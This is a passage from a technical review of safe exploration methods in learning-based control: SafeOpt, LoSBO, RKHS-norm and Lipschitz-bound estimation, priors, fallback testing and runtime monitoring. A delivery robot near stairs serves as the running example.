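where $E$ is the largest possible measurement error, $L$ the Lipschitz bound, $d$ the distance between the settings and $h$ the safety threshold. Suppose the delivery robot measures a safety value 3 degrees above the threshold. If its sensor is wrong by at most 0.2 degrees and $L$ is 2 degrees per metre, it can certify everything within (3 − 0.2) / 2 = 1.4 metres.

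LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process, but only to choose among settings that this rule has already certified. A poor statistical model can therefore lead to wasted tests but not unsafe ones. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, LoSBO's safety guarantee holds with certainty, while SafeOpt's holds only with high probability. There is no proof that LoSBO will find a good setting, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it would explore badly in some unusual cases.

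The comparison of the algorithms used 100 random functions with a true norm of 10, running 20 tests in each of 10,000 runs per function. Performance is how far the best setting found lies above the safety threshold, as a share of the largest possible margin.

| Algorithm and assumption | Runs that never started | Runs with an unsafe test | Unsafe runs on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
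| SafeOpt, two standard deviations | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO, correct slope and noise limits | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

The correct norm limit made SafeOpt safe, but it stopped nearly a third of the runs from starting. Doubling the limit stopped two-thirds. A correct limit is also not enough if other settings of the model are wrong. When the researchers made the length scale four times too long, roughly a tenth of the runs included an unsafe test. (The paper gives 12.57 per cent for all runs and 9.43 per cent for the worst function, which cannot both be right.)

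LoSBO's result depends on a Lipschitz bound, $L$, set 10 per cent above the steepest slope of the true function, which a real user would not know. The comparison includes SafeOpt with a norm limit that is too low, but not LoSBO with a Lipschitz bound that is too low, so it does not show which mistake would be worse.

Choosing the noise limit also takes judgement. If a setting is exactly at the threshold, an error of 0.2 can make it look unsafe and trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues doubled $E$ in their experiments to avoid such false alarms. Doubling $E$ for the robot would reduce its circle to 1.3 metres. Some sensors have no firm maximum error. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* lets practitioners describe the noise with recorded data instead, but its proof still needs the RKHS norm.

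Menn and colleagues extended LoSBO to several safety limits at once and used the extended algorithm to tune the controller that steers a real test car along a planned path. The car drove one lap with each combination of settings. The algorithm improved the controller, and the car never left the track or violated another safety limit. They suggest that engineers can estimate the bound $L$ by varying the settings in a simulator and recording how much the result changes, though the bound then depends on the simulator.

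### Estimating the norm from data

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) reply that LoSBO replaces the RKHS norm with two unknowns, the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit, and that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm. They keep the norm and estimate it during learning.

After each test, their program generates 1,000 random functions that fit all the measurements so far and calculates the norm of each. It can discard some of the largest norms, up to a number set by a formula (nearly 80 with the settings in their experiments), and it uses the largest remaining norm as its limit. A neural network also predicts the norm, and the program uses that prediction as the limit if it is higher. As measurements accumulate, the random functions become more alike and the limit gets tighter.

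To test the estimate, Tokmak and colleagues created 200 functions with known norms between 1 and 10. The estimate was too low for two of them, or 1 per cent, while the theory allowed 10 per cent. In an example with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe tests when the researchers set its limit on the norm to 1, and did not find the best setting when they set it to 25. The new algorithm found the best setting without making unsafe tests.

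They also trained policies for six simulated machines, including a lunar lander and a four-legged robot, then changed the simulations, for example by adding wind. The algorithm adapted each policy to the new conditions and improved its reward without running an unsafe test. SafeOpt often failed with a low limit, and with a high limit it mostly explored very little or stopped early. On a real Furuta pendulum, the new algorithm tuned two controller settings in 30 tests, all safe.

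The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. It allows the norm estimate a 10 per cent chance of failing and the confidence intervals a 1 per cent chance, so the proven probability of safety is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent. A robot that barely met this guarantee would make an unsafe test in about one run in nine. Practitioners could choose stricter settings, but the algorithm would then discard fewer large norms and explore more cautiously.

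The proof also assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. In practice there is one building with one floor, and nobody knows which distribution it came from. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the random functions in effect express a prior belief. The test with 200 functions cannot show whether that belief is right, because the researchers built those functions from the same kind of mathematical components that the algorithm uses. In an earlier version, *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) instead assumed that the average norm of the random functions is at least as high as the true one, which is no easier to check in a real building.

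Researchers from both sides later worked together on *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026). They agree that reasonable prior knowledge does not in general provide an upper limit on the norm. Their method measures a function on finer and finer grids and extrapolates to estimate its norm. Suppose the simplest function through the measurements has a squared norm of 16 when the points are 0.4 apart, 22 at 0.2 and 23.5 at 0.1. These values fit the curve $24-50h^2$, where $h$ is the spacing, so the estimated norm is $\sqrt{24}$, or about 4.9.

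This method requires noise-free measurements, safe access to the whole range and a function smooth enough for the extrapolation to work. Engineers have safe access when they approximate a slow control program with a faster one, because they can run the slow program as often as they like. The delivery robot doesn't have safe access, because it would have to measure the stairwell to find out how cautious it should be near stairwells.

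### What data can refute

A Lipschitz bound is easier than a norm bound to discuss with someone who knows the building. A caretaker can say whether a floor's slope ever changes by more than 2 degrees in a metre, but could not comment on a norm of 10. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) and *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* both prefer Lipschitz bounds because they are more intuitive. This is a good reason, although the caretaker could still be wrong about the slope.

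Engineers can also estimate the bound from recorded data. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a method that draws random pairs of recorded points, calculates how much the outcome changes per unit of distance between them, and keeps the largest value. After repeating this many times, it fits a distribution with an upper limit to the results and uses that limit as the Lipschitz constant. According to *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025), such estimates become exact only as the amount of data approaches infinity, and estimates from limited data need a confidence margin.

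Suppose the robot's recordings come from level corridors, where the slope never changes by more than 1.8 degrees per metre. The fitted distribution might end at 2. No two recorded points lie on opposite sides of the first stair's edge, so the calculation cannot reveal the jump there. To record such a pair, somebody would have to put the robot or a sensor at the edge. Fiedler and colleagues reject this kind of estimation for strict safety requirements because the measurements it uses must already be safe.

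Functions can also be steepest where the danger is. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a machine whose distance from its target is multiplied by a factor $a$ at every step. After 100,000 steps, the distance shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size if $a = 0.9999$, but grows to about 22,000 times that size if $a = 1.0001$. Recordings of safe settings would not show how abruptly the behaviour changes, whether the engineer is estimating a norm or a slope.

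Data can, however, prove that a bound is too low. Two readings $y$ and $y'$ contradict a Lipschitz bound if

$$|y-y'|>L\,d(x,x')+2E.$$

If the true value changes by at most $L = 2$ degrees per metre and each reading is off by at most $E = 0.2$ degrees, two readings taken half a metre apart can differ by at most 1.4 degrees. If they differ by 1.8, at least one of the two limits is wrong. A limit on the function's norm is wrong if the lowest-norm function that fits noise-free measurements has a norm above that limit.

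The same applies when the norm describes the error of a simulator, as it does in the method of Vignola and colleagues. For a kernel with a maximum of 1, an error of 0.3 at any point means the norm is at least 0.3. But the norm may be much higher even if the error never exceeds 0.3, because a small error that fluctuates rapidly has a high norm. A more accurate simulator usually justifies a smaller upper limit on the norm, but the measured errors do not determine how small.

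### When the accurate prior was less safe

In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) gave one agent several kinds of prior knowledge and found that more accurate knowledge did not always lead to fewer accidents.

The agent had to cross a grid like RECREG's Bridge Crossing world, with the same 4 per cent chance of slipping in a random wrong direction. It could see dangerous squares up to two steps away but did not know where its moves would lead. Its prior knowledge consisted of a weight for each of five outcomes, and each weight worked like a count of imaginary tries. The uninformed agent had a weight of 1 for every outcome, which made them all equally likely. The other two agents also had a weight of 1 for each wrong outcome, but they had a higher weight for the intended one. The roughly informed agent's weight was 12, which gave each wrong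 outcome a probability of 1/16, or 6.25 per cent. The accurately informed agent's weight was 96, which gave each wrong outcome its true probability of 1 per cent.

Before each move, the agent estimated the probability of entering a dangerous square within two steps and added a margin for its own uncertainty:

$$\Phi=\bar\rho+\sqrt{\frac{V\,C}{1-C}}.$$

Here $\bar\rho$ is the estimated risk, $V$ is its variance and $C$ is the required confidence, which falls as the agent revisits a square. If $\bar\rho$ is 1 per cent, the standard deviation is also 1 per cent and $C$ is 0.8, then $\Phi$ is 3 per cent. The agent chose among the moves whose $\Phi$ was below the permitted risk. If no move qualified, it took the one with the lowest estimated risk.

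| Prior knowledge | Permitted risk | Episodes | Successful crossings | Episodes ending in danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| None | 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Rough | 33% | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 |
| Rough | 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary learning with a penalty | none set | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

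The figures are averages over ten agents. With a permitted risk of 1 per cent, the accurately informed agent had almost 30 times as many accidents as the roughly informed one. Mitta and colleagues explain that the accurately informed agent correctly estimated a 1 per cent risk of slipping from a square next to the danger, so it went there. The roughly informed agent overestimated this risk and kept one square further away. The accurately informed agent took all the risk its designers permitted, and that risk added up over many moves. When they reduced the limit to 0.33 per cent, this agent was nearly as safe as the roughly informed one and learned faster than any other agent.

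The rough prior was also less reliable than it appears in the table. When the researchers added diagonal moves, the agent with the rough prior and a 1 per cent limit crossed the bridge in only 17.6 of 500 episodes and had 14.5 accidents. The agent with the accurate prior and a 0.33 per cent limit crossed in 430 episodes and had 2.2 accidents. An agent that is safe because its estimates are too pessimistic may stop being safe or useful after a small change to the task.

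The uninformed agent with the strict limit shows that a safety threshold cannot replace knowledge. Near a dangerous square, it rated every move too risky and picked one at random. If that move did no harm, the agent then rated it the safest and kept repeating it. One agent kept choosing "stay" until it slipped off its square.

The more important case for a practitioner may be an agent that is confidently wrong, which none of these agents was. Suppose the delivery robot has the accurate prior's weights, but a polished floor makes it slide towards the stairs on 30 per cent of moves. After $n$ tries, its average estimate of that risk is $(1+0.3n)/(100+n)$, which reaches 10 per cent only after 45 tries and about 13 slides. With the rough prior's weights, this takes three tries. A prior with a weight of 100 should therefore rest on evidence equivalent to at least 100 tries on the same kind of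 floor.

### Counting failures

Practitioners can test a fallback policy by running it and counting failures. If it fails in a fraction $p$ of independent episodes, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.001$ and $n = 3{,}000$, this is about 5 per cent. After 3,000 episodes without a failure, they can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. If they see one failure, they need about 4,700 episodes in total to reach the same conclusion.

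Running 3,000 episodes takes five months at 20 episodes a day. The result would still be far too weak for a robot whose chance of a fatal accident must not exceed 1 per cent over 1,000 episodes, or about 0.001 per cent per episode. The designers would need about 300,000 episodes without a failure to confirm that rate.

Some episodes also have to start where the exploring robot might need the fallback, such as at full speed a metre from the stairs, so the test is itself a risky form of exploration. A fallback with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 episodes would break three robots, on average, in a test of 3,000 episodes. Testers can reduce the damage by taping the outline of a stairwell on a level floor and counting how often the robot crosses it. They would still have to test separately whether the sensors detect a real edge, for example with the robot on a tether.

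### Measuring a model's errors

A calibration check tests whether a model's uncertainty estimates are realistic. Engineers set aside some measurements, let the model predict them and count how many lie outside its prediction intervals. With 200 braking tests and 95 per cent intervals, about 10 should lie outside. If 25 do, the model is overconfident. The measurements should come from the conditions the robot is about to enter, since a model may be well calibrated on carpet but not on tiles.

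SafeOpt's proof requires the intervals to hold at every point at once, so passing this check is not enough. Two-standard-deviation intervals are supposed to contain about 95 per cent of values at any single point, but in the experiment by Fiedler and colleagues they missed the function somewhere in more than a quarter of the data sets, and one miss is enough to allow an unsafe test.

To measure the sim-to-real gap, engineers can send the same commands to the simulator and the robot and record the differences. If the largest error in 59 independent braking tests is 0.25 metres, they can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of future errors under the same conditions will be no larger. To cover 99 per cent with the same confidence, they need 299 tests. SOOPER's proof requires an error bound that holds for every state and action, so the engineers still need a safety margin and a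 physical reason to think that errors can't be much larger, such as a known minimum grip for that type of tyre and floor.

### Noticing a wrong model during operation

A runtime monitor repeats such checks while the robot works. At each step, it compares the predicted state with the one the robot reaches. If the designers assumed a maximum error of 0.3 metres, a single error of 0.4 metres disproves the assumption and the monitor can switch to the fallback.

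To check a probability, the monitor has to count how often the event happens. Suppose the designers' model gives each move a 4 per cent chance of a slide, and the robot slides five times in its first 20 moves on a polished floor away from the stairs. If the model were right, the chance of five or more slides would be about 1 in 1,000. The robot should then keep away from edges on that floor until somebody has corrected the probability.

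The confidence intervals that SafeOpt already computes can also serve as a monitor. If a new interval for a point doesn't overlap the intersection of the earlier ones, at least one interval was wrong. The algorithm should then stop treating as safe every point it certified using those intervals, and keep only the starting area and points where its measurements are clearly above the threshold.

*MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) presents a safety filter that recalculates local Lipschitz constants at every step of operation. This keeps the constants suited to the machine's current state but makes the filter somewhat more conservative. The filter calculates the constants from its model of the dynamics, so they will be wrong if the model is wrong. Detecting this error would require a separate comparison with real measurements.

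To prevent harm, a monitor also needs evidence that an assumption is wrong before the harm occurs. If a robot crosses a level floor that ends in a stairwell, none of its measurements will violate its assumed Lipschitz bound until the robot falls.

### From knowledge to methods

The table lists a question and a test for each kind of knowledge, and the methods that become reasonable if the answer is good.

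| Knowledge | Question | Test | Methods it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of harm | Which harmful outcomes would cost nothing under our definition? | Apply the cost function to past accidents; ask the people who work there | CMDPs, and every method below that uses a cost |
| Model of the dynamics | How often does each move go wrong on this surface? | Repeat moves on the same surface away from danger | Shields, barrier functions, RECREG |
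| Fallback policy | How often does it fail from the states where it will take over? | Count failures; 3,000 clean episodes give about 0.1% | Exploring within the slack; SOOPER, if the simulator's error is also known |
| Limit on the simulator's error | How wrong has the simulator been in these conditions? | Run the same commands on both; monitor errors during operation | SOOPER and SBSRL, if the model assumptions also hold |
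| Lipschitz bound | How much can safety change within a metre? | Ask an expert; look for steeper pairs of readings | LoSBO with a noise limit; SafeMDP with a suitable statistical model |
| RKHS norm | Can we measure the function everywhere, safely and without noise? | Extrapolate from finer grids; check calibration | SafeOpt with its proven intervals |
| Analogies | Do the same moves have the same results in both places? | Compare frequencies on both surfaces | ASE |
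| Earlier experience | Did the old sites contain the dangers of the new one? | Leave one old site out of training and test on it | Learned priors, critics and instincts, without a guarantee |
| A mentor | Can this person recognise the danger and answer in time? | Stage dangerous and harmless cases; time the answers | Blocking, and asking for help |
| A general-purpose model | Do its warnings come before accidents and not at other times? | Use recorded accidents; reverse the captions | Extra warnings that can only stop the robot |

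A practitioner with good answers in two rows can combine them. If the robot explores only where both a Lipschitz bound and a Gaussian process certify safety, it stays safe as long as either set of assumptions is correct. The robot will explore less, and the second check adds little if both sets of assumptions come from recordings of the same level corridors.

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) offers a 15-item checklist for a whole project. Practitioners first specify ethical requirements, the reward, the constraints and how much the environment may vary. They then look for recorded data, a simulator, experts and non-experts, and choose training methods for robustness, safety and exploration. Finally, they consider safety layers, such as human intervention, a shield, and records that help explain failures.

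This checklist is better than the table for finding out what knowledge exists, and it covers matters the table leaves out, such as privacy and a badly chosen reward. It is less useful for checking whether that knowledge is correct. For example, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez warn that simulators always differ from reality and recommend training methods that tolerate the difference, but the checklist includes no way to measure it. They also recommend a shield with a recovery action if the system can detect a violation from the current state and proposed action, but the checklist includes no test of how often detection or recovery fails. However, their advice to record every state, action and reward would supply much of the data for such tests.

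A direct test of whether checks improve deployment would compare the number of accidents in similar projects with and without them. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez drew their checklist from a review of research and made no such comparison. The other studies provide indirect evidence. Simulations by Fiedler and colleagues show how much harm a wrong norm limit can do, some of which a check that caught the error would have prevented. Tetteh and Fleming's second study found that their camera-based danger score gave no warning of collisions, which also shows the value of checking. Neither result shows how often an engineering team would catch such an error in time, or how often a passed test would make the team overconfident.

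### When no assumption can be confirmed

If the designers cannot confirm any of these assumptions, the robot should not explore where one mistake could destroy it or injure someone. They may be able to change the environment instead. A gate across the stairwell makes the fall impossible whatever the robot does, and a caretaker can check it, which is much easier than verifying an RKHS norm. A lower top speed or softer bumpers can make some otherwise serious collisions mild enough for the robot to learn from.

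Where no such change is possible, the robot can train in a simulator and then work under supervision with a fixed policy. The designers still have to test that policy, but it won't change afterward. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez also describe systems in which the agent only makes suggestions and a person decides, although this doesn't suit tasks that leave the person no time to decide.

A porter could steer the delivery robot by remote control for the first few months. Parcels would still arrive while the robot recorded slopes, slides and stopping distances. The designers could then test their bounds against these records, starting with the corridors where the porter has driven most often, before they let the robot choose its own route.
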